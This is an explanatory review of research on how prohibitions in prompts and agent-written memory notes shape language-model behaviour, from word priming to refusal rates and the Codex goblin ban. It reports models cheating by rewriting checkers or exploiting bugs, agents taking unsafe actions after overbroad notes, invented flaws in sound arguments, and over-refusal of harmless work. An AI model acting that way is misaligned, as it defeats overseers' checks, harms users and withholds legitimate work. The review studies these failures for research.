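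Greater capability may not solve the problem either. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that more capable models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences in one of its tests, perhaps because they pay more attention to everything in the prompt. In one example, a user asked for a gift for a cat. Unrelated preferences stored in memory made words such as "reunion" and "lively" more likely, and the answer drifted towards a party. Priming by a preference thus produced the same kind of error as applying a rule too widely.

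### Agents that write their own rules

In these experiments, researchers or users wrote the rules. An agent with a memory often writes its own, and it may turn one complaint into a general prohibition. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, studied this mainly in recent Claude models. One experiment began with an instruction to stop asking for permission:

1. The agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked the user to confirm, the user replied with a line such as "you don't need to keep asking me."
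2. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.
3. In a new session, the agent received the note and a simulated high-stakes task, such as a large payment. A reason to check with the user, or a problem that a safety check would reveal, was there to find.

Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took an unsafe action in less than 1% of cases. With a note, the rate rose to 66–81% for Sonnet and 35–58% for Opus, depending on the set of tasks. The agents extended "don't ask" from deleting a file to moving money. They even skipped checks they could have made without bothering the user.

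An agent can overextend a rule when it writes the note or when it later acts on the note. To separate these two effects, Liang and colleagues gave some agents the original conversation instead of a note. The rate of unsafe actions still rose to between 10% and 60%, so the agents overextended the rule even when they could see that it came from a minor chore. Notes usually led to more unsafe actions than the conversation did, probably because they left out that context. One Sonnet note recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions." In an audit of 599 notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said. However, the broadest notes did not consistently lead to the most unsafe actions, so a developer can't identify the dangerous notes just by reading them.

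In a second experiment, a user described a setback caused by overly kind feedback, such as failing an exam after someone had let errors through, and the agent wrote a note about it. A model given this note later assessed 40 sound arguments. Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of them with the note and about 1% without it. The rate with the note was 54% for Claude Fable 5 and 46% for Claude Opus 4.8, and no model exceeded 4% without a note.

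Notes from users who had asked for kindness pushed judgments the other way, and models missed more real errors. The effect therefore depends at least partly on the note's content. It was also much smaller when models graded strong solutions to math olympiad problems, where the notes about harmful kindness lowered grades by at most 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 3. Models may find it harder to invent flaws in a proof than in an argument in ordinary prose, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

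Agents also write lessons about their own mistakes and successes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes an agent in simulated science experiments that recorded that changing the state of a substance may require a lighter, fire source or oven. This lesson is sensible for boiling water, but the agent may also follow it and look for an oven when the task is to freeze water.

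*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a test of how the breadth of such lessons affects later performance. After each task, an agent wrote a rule, reminder or correction, and the researchers compared its later performance with and without that text in memory. Broad, vague lessons did more harm on other tasks than specific ones. The harm built up as the agent added more of them, especially if it kept every lesson that had helped on the original task. Some harmful lessons contained a valid rule stated too generally, and narrowing the rule could reduce the harm while keeping its benefit on similar tasks. If the toy shop's assistant had responded to one complaint by noting "never discuss pistols," the equivalent fix would be to limit the note to real firearms.

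## Comparisons of wording

The toy shop's rule about weapons could name them or only describe them, use capitals, give a reason, or add that water pistols are allowed. To test whether these choices matter, an experiment has to keep the rule's goal fixed and change only the wording. Most such experiments use word limits or rules for coding agents, because software can check whether a model followed them. No published comparison seems to vary the wording of a ban and then count refusals of harmless requests that resemble the banned ones, so the evidence is only indirectly relevant to the shop's problem.

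### Naming the target or describing it

A ban that doesn't name its target gives the model no word to copy, so it ought to cause less priming. Rana suggests such bans but tested only one wording, which always named the forbidden word.

Ramnauth and Scassellati compared naming a forbidden concept with describing it. One prompt told Llama-3.1-8B not to mention "white bear", and another told it not to mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions. None of the outputs they analyzed under either ban named the concept, but under both bans the outputs were about 0.012 closer in meaning to it than outputs from prompts that didn't refer to it. Describing the concept instead of naming it therefore brought no measured benefit.

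Dropping the outputs that broke a ban can't have hidden much of a difference, since there were at most 33 of 408 under the direct ban and 28 under the indirect one. A bigger problem is that the direct ban worked too well to leave much room for improvement. The indirect ban was also stricter, because it ruled out allusions as well as mentions. A better test would use words that a direct ban is known to make more likely, such as those in the 62 prompts on which Rana's ban clearly backfired.

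Gumaan's game experiments give some support for leaving the target out, since error messages that didn't repeat the failed move disturbed the models' preferences much less than those that did. This evidence is limited because the models were tiny and the messages reported errors rather than banning moves.

A third choice is to forbid a category, such as "any animal" instead of "white bear". This also keeps the word out of the prompt, but it covers more harmless things, which risks more overextended avoidance. Small Qwen3 models given a list of 21 forbidden categories tended to fit harmless requests into one of them. Nobody seems to have compared forbidding a category with forbidding a named target while keeping the goal the same.

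### Turning a ban into a request

Some prohibitions have an exact positive equivalent. "Do not use more or fewer than eight words" means the same as "Answer using exactly eight words." *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 short questions that had to be answered in a required number of words, with the requirement worded in several ways. The table shows average compliance for 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The required number varied, and 8 is one example.

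| Instruction | Answers with the right number of words |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly 8 words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than 8 words." | 39.0% |
| "Never use more or fewer than 8 words." | 40.8% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than 8." | 28.9% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly 8 words." | 46.9% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly 8 words." | 50.1% |

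Most of the negative versions did worse than the request, but negation can't be the whole explanation, because "Do not fail to answer using exactly 8 words" worked as well as the request, and some requests worked badly. In nine of the models, compliance fell from 54.9% to 36.7% when the instruction became "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly 8."

In each of the study's comparisons, every wording that contained the phrase "exactly 8 words" did better than every wording that didn't. Stating the desired output in a familiar phrase may matter more than whether the sentence contains "not". This is only a plausible reading, because the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

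A second task, in which models had to use a given word exactly once, produced something close to overextended avoidance. Six models succeeded 77.4% of the time when the instruction was a request, 55.3% when it said what not to do, and 44.3% when it said what to avoid. The usual mistake was to leave the word out. With a seventh model included, answers without the required word rose from 22.8% under the request to 58.9% under the "avoid" wording, the opposite of what priming would produce. The models seem to have avoided the word itself instead of the wrong number of uses.

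The models behind this average differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed, while GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and two others did much worse with the negative wordings. Negative wording helped on one task, which required answers in JSON, a strict format for structured data. Compliance on this task was 13.1% with a request, 16.1% with "do not" and 20.6% with "avoid".

Coding agents offer a more realistic test, because developers often give them standing instructions in a file such as AGENTS.md, which they read at the start of each session. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) used 86 tasks from 10 real projects and added one rule to the end of these files, requiring a short comment in every Python function that the agent added or changed. A session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

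| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment to every function you add or modify" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| "If you add or modify a function, add the comment" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| "Never add or modify a function without the comment" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

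The table gives shortened wordings. Sonnet 5 followed the direct request about four times as often as the prohibition, but the difference for Opus 5 was too small to be reliable. The prohibition awkwardly combines "never" with "without", and the experiment had only one sentence of each type. The prohibition also requires an action, so a low figure means the agent failed to add something and can't be a sign of priming.

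When a positive instruction can express the whole rule, both studies favor it over a ban. A ban on "Paris" or on weapons has no exact positive equivalent, because the model could say countless other things.

### Giving the model something else to do

The best evidence that it helps to pair a ban with an alternative comes from experiments on cheating. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written description. A model that followed the description would fail, so any model that passed must have cheated.

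The researchers compared four prompts on a set of problems whose tests required two different answers to the same question. All four prompts included the sentence "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS". GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with either of the two shortest prompts. With the longest, which told the models to stop and explain the problem if a test was flawed, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%.

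The models had no tools for editing files in this version, so the capitalized ban forbade something they could hardly do. They presumably cheated in other ways, such as writing code that counts how often it has run and changes its answer. The longest prompt also told them not to shape their code to pass the tests. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the alternative and how much from a ban that covered the right behavior.

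Zhong and colleagues tested the alternative more directly on larger software tasks. The prompt was already strict, and they added the option to submit a phrase that asked for human help and ended the task. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The models, all now old, also did slightly worse on the original, solvable tasks, perhaps because they sometimes asked for help when they didn't need it.

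Suggesting a replacement for a forbidden word also makes sense as a remedy for priming, because it raises the probability of an acceptable answer. No experiment seems to have tested this by comparing prompts that only forbid a word with prompts that also suggest a replacement.

### Adding a reason

In the experiment with AGENTS.md files, the reason given for the rule was that the company's audit system used the comment to find functions an agent had touched. Adding this reason made gpt-oss-120b follow the rule about three times as often, but Sonnet 5's compliance fell from 71.6% to 49.4%. The other two models' compliance hardly changed. Tsuchida and colleagues point out that the sentences they compared also differ in length, which might explain some of the drop.

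This rule required an action, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reason helps a model obey a ban. A reason might be more useful against overextended avoidance. If the shop wrote "do not discuss weapons, because we don't want customers to think we sell real ones", the model would have grounds to answer a question about water pistols. Researchers have not tested this yet.

### Stricter commands

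Some models follow a rule more reliably when it sounds more like an order. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, a 2026 study of compliance, varied the verb in a regulation. When a regulator "expects" something, Grok complied 92% to 100% of the time, depending on how strongly the rule was enforced, and DeepSeek complied 75% to 100% of the time. Compliance dropped sharply when the verb was "recommends". GPT-OSS always complied with all seven verbs tested.

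The word for the penalty also affected compliance in some models. In one condition, Gemini's compliance was 36 percentage points lower when the penalty was called a "charge" instead of a "fine", perhaps because a charge sounds like a price for permission.

Making an instruction sterner doesn't reliably help once it is clearly an order. In the word-count experiment, "never" worked about as well as "do not". When Peng and colleagues forbade models to reveal an answer, adding a threat of punishment didn't change the models' measured dependence on that answer.

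Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested progressively stronger instructions against cheating at games such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi. They gave models access to files that included the solution and a program with an exploitable bug. One set of prompts only told the model to win. A second also told it to follow the rules, and a third told it to play fairly and forbade hacks or other unintended behavior. Each set had three paraphrases, so the results don't depend on one wording.

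Cheating fell at each step in all five models they tested, but it did not disappear in any of them, even with the explicit ban. The models also differ a great deal in how readily they cheat. In separate runs without that ban, on five games that included Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, the same models exploited a planted bug this often:

| Model | Runs in which it exploited a planted bug |
|---|---|
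| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 40% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 40% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 50% |

These figures come from only about 25 runs per model. Each run also lasted three games instead of one, so the figures don't show how much the ban reduced cheating in each model.

Raising the stakes had little effect. Claude and Gemini cheated less when prompts warned that the model would be replaced if it lost, even though such a warning might be expected to encourage cheating. The warnings were about losing, so these results don't show what threatening to punish cheating would do.

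A stricter ban can also do harm if it stays in the prompt during training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on puzzles that required combining numbers to reach a target. The model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the program that checked the answer. It had seen a few examples of cheating in earlier training, and without a ban it ended up cheating on about 96% of the puzzles.

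Khalifa and colleagues tried two bans on cheating. In the milder one, they told the model not to change the checking program and to use legitimate arithmetic. In the stricter one, they added capitals, forbade "any tricks" and warned that cheating would invalidate the solution. Both bans kept cheating below 20%, but the model solved about 40% of the puzzles honestly with the milder ban and none with the stricter one. When the researchers instead removed the examples of cheating before training, the model solved about 78% honestly and hardly cheated.

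The model may have become too cautious to attempt legitimate solutions, which would be an extreme case of overextended avoidance. Training could also have broken down for some other reason. The stricter ban differed from the milder one in several ways at once, and no experiment here changed only the capitals, so we can't tell whether the capitals or the warning caused the result.

### Whether a ban did worse than silence

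An explicit ban reduced cheating compared with no ban in both the games and the number puzzles. *ImpossibleBench* doesn't allow this comparison because all its prompts contained a ban. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiment, the bans did slightly worse than no ban on closeness in meaning, but not on explicit mentions.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests coding agents that overstep their task, comes closest to showing a failure of the whole approach. In several categories of misbehavior, guidelines alone produced worse results than no guidelines. The paper attributes this to guidelines that asked for careful, precise work while the agents had only general-purpose tools, which disrupted editing habits that had worked. This explanation doesn't involve priming, and the guidelines mainly encouraged caution, so the result is not clear evidence that naming a forbidden action makes it more common.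 It is still a reason to test rules before relying on them.

### Repetition and position

People often repeat a ban to give it more force. Mann and colleagues summarize their white bear experiments as showing that repetition supports suppression, but the repetition was in their distracting text, not in the ban. They did not compare a ban stated once with the same ban stated several times, so their results don't show whether repeating a ban helps. Repeating a ban also repeats the forbidden word, so it could increase priming as well as obedience.

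Researchers have given more attention to position. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), Tsuchida and colleagues tested one rule at five positions, from the top of an instruction file to the bottom, in files of 25 to 500 lines. They report that neither the rule's position nor the file's length changed compliance, and neither did splitting the instructions across several files or adding a conflicting instruction. By contrast, longer and more detailed safety rules made small Qwen3 models refuse more harmless requests, but those rules also differed in content.

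Position within a sentence may matter more. When Zhan and colleagues put the required word count at the end of a request, compliance was 11.5 points lower than with another long request that gave it earlier. Both requests were phrased positively, so we don't know whether a forbidden word should come early or late in a ban.

### Conditions and exceptions

The most obvious remedy for overextended avoidance is to state an exception. The shop could write "do not discuss weapons, but water pistols and foam swords are fine." *AgentGuard* (2026) applies this idea to rules for coding agents. Its software analyzes past mistakes and generates rules with separate fields for when the rule applies, what not to do, when the forbidden action is allowed, and what to do instead. The exception field stays empty unless the task permits the action under some conditions. The format is sensible, but evaluating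 the whole system wouldn't show whether the exceptions help.

Exceptions might also reduce compliance. In the experiment with AGENTS.md files, agents followed the rule less often when it began with "if", even though it applied to the same functions. Compliance fell from 78.0% to 64.2% in Opus 5 and from 71.6% to 35.6% in Sonnet 5. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent has to judge whether the condition applies before it can follow the rule, which makes the rule easier to overlook. An exception requires a similar judgment. The shop could test this by asking about real weapons, toy weapons and deliveries, with and without the exception.

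### One rule in several wordings

Suppose the shop starts with "Do not discuss weapons." In the table, "supported" means that in a comparison, the same kind of change made models follow a rule more often or misbehave less. "Contradicted" means that a comparison tested for such a benefit and showed none. The evidence comes from other tasks, so even a supported change needs a test on the shop's own questions.

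| New wording | What changed | Failure it might reduce | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not discuss objects made to injure people." | Describes the target | Priming | Contradicted in one small model |
| "Do not discuss any dangerous products." | Names a category | Priming | Untested |
| "Discuss only our toys and their delivery." | Turns the ban into a request | Disobedience | Supported for word counts and coding rules, contradicted for JSON |
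| "Do not discuss weapons. If a customer asks, offer to help them choose a toy." | Adds an alternative | Disobedience and priming | Supported for cheating on code, untested for priming |
| "Do not discuss weapons, because we sell only toys." | Adds a reason | Both failures | Untested for bans, mixed for requests |
| "Never discuss weapons." | Replaces "do not" with "never" | Disobedience | Contradicted for word counts |
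| "DO NOT DISCUSS WEAPONS." | Adds capitals | Disobedience | Untested |
| "Do not discuss weapons. Remember, do not discuss weapons." | Repeats the ban | Disobedience | Untested |
| The original sentence, moved to the top of the prompt | Changes the position | Disobedience | Contradicted for coding rules |
| "Do not discuss real weapons. Questions about water pistols and foam swords are fine." | Adds an exception | Overextended avoidance | Untested |

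## What developers advise and what deployed systems show

Companies that build language models publish advice on prompting them, and they see far more use of their models than outside researchers do. But they rarely publish the tests behind the advice, and when a company fixes a problem in a product, it has little reason to keep running a version without the fix for comparison.

### Advice on bans, reasons and bad examples

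Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* (November 2026 version) advises developers to tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do. For example, it replaces "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs". (Markdown uses symbols such as asterisks to mark headings, bold text and lists.) The guide also says that removing Markdown from the prompt can reduce Markdown in the answer, which amounts to advice against priming. It gives no figures, but controlled comparisons of wording also mostly favor telling a model what to do when that can express the whole rule.

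The guide also recommends giving reasons for instructions. It calls "NEVER use ellipses" less effective than a version that keeps the ban but explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. According to the guide, Claude can generalize from the explanation. That helps if the model also leaves out other symbols that can't be read aloud, but generalizing can also extend a rule to things its author meant to allow.

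OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, written for a model OpenAI has since surpassed, advises using words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" only for rules without exceptions. For judgment calls, such as when to search or ask for clarification, it recommends telling the model how to decide. Under this advice, the toy shop's prompt could keep "never" for revealing a customer's address, but should explain how to recognize a question about real weapons.

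There is less advice about negative examples. The system prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 includes "using positive and negative examples" among the techniques the model can recommend to users. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* contains a prompt that uses both to make the model's prose less dense. The prompt defines "mannered prose", gives plain alternatives to phrases such as "a dial worth turning", and explains why such phrases irritate readers. The guide says that a single sentence asking the model to remove all mannered prose also tends to work, so the bad examples may add little, but it doesn't compare the two versions.

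### Old rules and newer models

A rule that corrected an older model's habit can do harm in a newer model that doesn't have it. Earlier Claude models overused bullet points and bold text in chat, so many developers added rules against them. Claude Fable 5.1 tends to use too little formatting, and Anthropic warns that the old rules can suppress structure the content needs. Anthropic recommends deleting those rules or saying when a list would be useful.

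Forceful wording can cause a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did. If a developer wrote "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because an older model used the tool too rarely, these models may use it too often. Anthropic suggests "Use this tool when..." instead. This advice is about forceful requests, so it is only weak evidence that models might also apply a forceful ban too broadly.

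Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* extends the warning to skills, which are instruction files for particular kinds of task. Skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse. The guide also says that a short request for brevity works as well as listing each wordy habit to avoid.

Anthropic followed its own advice with Claude Code, its coding agent. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), it reports removing more than 80% of the agent's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The old prompt told the model to write no comments by default and never to write long comment blocks. Anthropic acknowledges that this was wrong for some requests, since very complex code may need a long comment and some users prefer them, but it accepted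 this because older models often wrote incorrect comments. The new prompt tells the model to match the comments, names and style of the surrounding code.

This is a clear case of a developer knowingly accepting some overextended avoidance. But the result doesn't show that the bans were hurting performance, because Anthropic reports only that removing them caused no loss. The company also removed repeated instructions and moved guidance on code review into files that the model loads when needed. A test that checks only whether a program works wouldn't detect a missing comment.

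### Bans in the prompts that developers publish

The sample prompts in Anthropic's guides contain many bans, despite the advice to tell a model what to do. The table gives sentence counts for three of these prompts.

| Purpose of the sample prompt | Sentences | Sentences that begin with "do not", "don't", "never" or "avoid" |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing lists and bold text | 9 | 3 |
| Preventing unnecessary changes to code | 8 | 5 |
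| Handling payments and financial records | 13 | 5 |

These prompts are meant to restrict the model, so bans probably make up a smaller share of a complete system prompt. The first prompt also contains the asterisks it tells the model to avoid, although the same guide recommends removing Markdown from prompts.

Several of the bans come with an alternative. The payments prompt forbids the model to send money, then tells it to prepare the request and let a person release the payment. Other sample prompts limit how far a rule extends. The Anthropic guide gives rules for children's medicine doses, worded differently for different models. One version adds that adults asking about their own medicine should get the standard dose. This looks like protection against overextended avoidance, though the guide doesn't explain why the line was added.

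A sample prompt for web design tells the model to avoid overused fonts such as Inter and Arial. It then warns that the model still tends to settle on common choices, such as Space Grotesk. Perhaps earlier bans on the most common fonts moved the model to the next most likely one. If so, the bans would have failed in their purpose but not backfired, since the model would still have avoided the banned fonts.

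Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes fixes nearby code or adds features that nobody requested. In testing, Anthropic found that a prompt made up largely of "don't" instructions substantially reduced these additions, with no measurable change in how often the model completed the task. The prompt ends with a reminder that it applies only to extras and that the model should still implement everything the task asks for. Anthropic also found in testing that Claude Fable 5.2 kept thinking before it answered at medium and higher effort settings even when told not to, and recommends lowering the setting instead. The first result is evidence that negative instructions can work on a recent model. In the second, the model didn't follow the instruction, but there is no sign that the instruction made it think more.

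The continued use of bans shows that developers consider them worth including, but not that they work better than positive instructions. Claude Code's old prompt shows that instructions can stay in a product after newer models stop needing them. If a single bad answer would do serious damage, a company may also keep a ban that makes some ordinary answers worse.

Outsiders can check only some of these prompts. Anthropic's *System prompts* publishes the instructions used in Claude's website and mobile apps, with several dated versions for some models. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) praises the company's openness but notes that it doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Cowork. The dated versions show when Anthropic changed a rule, but not how often the model misbehaved before and after. The published prompts also don't apply to the API, the service through which other software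 uses the model, so a researcher who tests Claude through the API is testing it without the rules that people using the app get.

### Refusal rates in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers the safety and abilities of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. According to the card, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 responded safely to a high share of harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models.

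Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests related to cybersecurity much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. Without both models' refusal rates for each kind of request, we can't tell whether Sonnet 5 also became better at telling them apart.

Figures for an older model show how much such rates depend on the test. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, responded safely to 99.78% of harmful requests and refused 0.23% of harmless ones, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's report. That refusal rate is more than four times Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.05%, but still only about one in 430 harmless requests.

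The statistic *d′* measures how well a model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If we treat every safe response as a refusal, Opus 4.5's *d′* is about 5.7. Jordan's tests of the newer Opus 5 on public benchmarks give about 2.3, even with refusals by Anthropic's classifier included. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at telling requests apart. Jordan's test was much harder because it used harmless requests chosen because earlier models had refused them. Developers also choose their own test requests, so a lower refusal rate in one company's system card doesn't mean its model is less prone to over-refusal than a competitor's.

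System cards also offer some evidence that rules in prompts work in deployed products. Safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says that updates to the app's prompt largely addressed worse responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. These results don't show whether the same rules also cause over-refusal.

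### Safeguards that stop legitimate work

The clearest cases of new restrictions blocking legitimate use come from classifiers that run alongside a model. Claude Fable 5 launched with classifiers for offensive cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic warned developers that these could also block harmless security work and beneficial life sciences research.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks when outside testers ran it on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks. A classifier flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology", and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over. The restriction did cause the failure, but it came from a classifier and not from the model's prompt, so the incident doesn't show whether naming a forbidden topic makes a model avoid similar ones.

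Anthropic later adjusted the safeguards. Those for Fable 5.1 block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more readily than those for Opus 5. Anthropic also advises developers to ask "Are there any bugs in this program?" instead of "Does this program compile without errors?", because the safeguards are more likely to block the second question.

Some developers' prompts still tell the model to explain its reasoning in the answer, which was once a common way to improve accuracy. With Fable 5, this instruction can trigger the classifier that guards against extracting the model's reasoning. A developer who sees more refusals after changing models might blame a ban in the prompt when this instruction is the cause.

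### The ban on goblins

In April 2026, *Wired* reported a strange instruction in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes its wording. It told the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Anyone who saw the ban beside an answer full of goblins might conclude that it had backfired. In fact the goblins came first, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains:

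1. OpenAI trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. The training reward tended to favor metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, it gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.
2. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.
3. The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI believes that answers containing these words then entered the data for later training and reinforced it.
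4. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause.
5. Employees noticed the goblins while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added the ban.

The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which makes the mentions about 78 times as frequent per response with the personality as without it. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though OpenAI gave the reward only when the prompt was present. Inoculation prompting relies on a behavior staying tied to the prompt used in training, but the goblin mentions also increased without that prompt.

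The ban was therefore a response to the models' mentions of goblins, not their original cause. OpenAI doesn't report whether the ban reduced these mentions, but there is some reason to expect that it did. OpenAI had identified all six creatures named in the ban as verbal habits, and in Rana's experiment bans lowered a word's probability most when the model was already likely to use it. The risk of overextended avoidance comes more from the words "other creatures". They extend the ban to frogs, although OpenAI found that most of its models' mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a model can answer a user's question about frogs only under the exception for relevant animals.

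OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban. Anyone with access to GPT-5.5 in Codex could use it to run the same tasks with and without the instruction and count the mentions of creatures. A complete test would also include a version of the instruction that mentions goblins without forbidding them, and a few requests for programs about frogs or pigeons.
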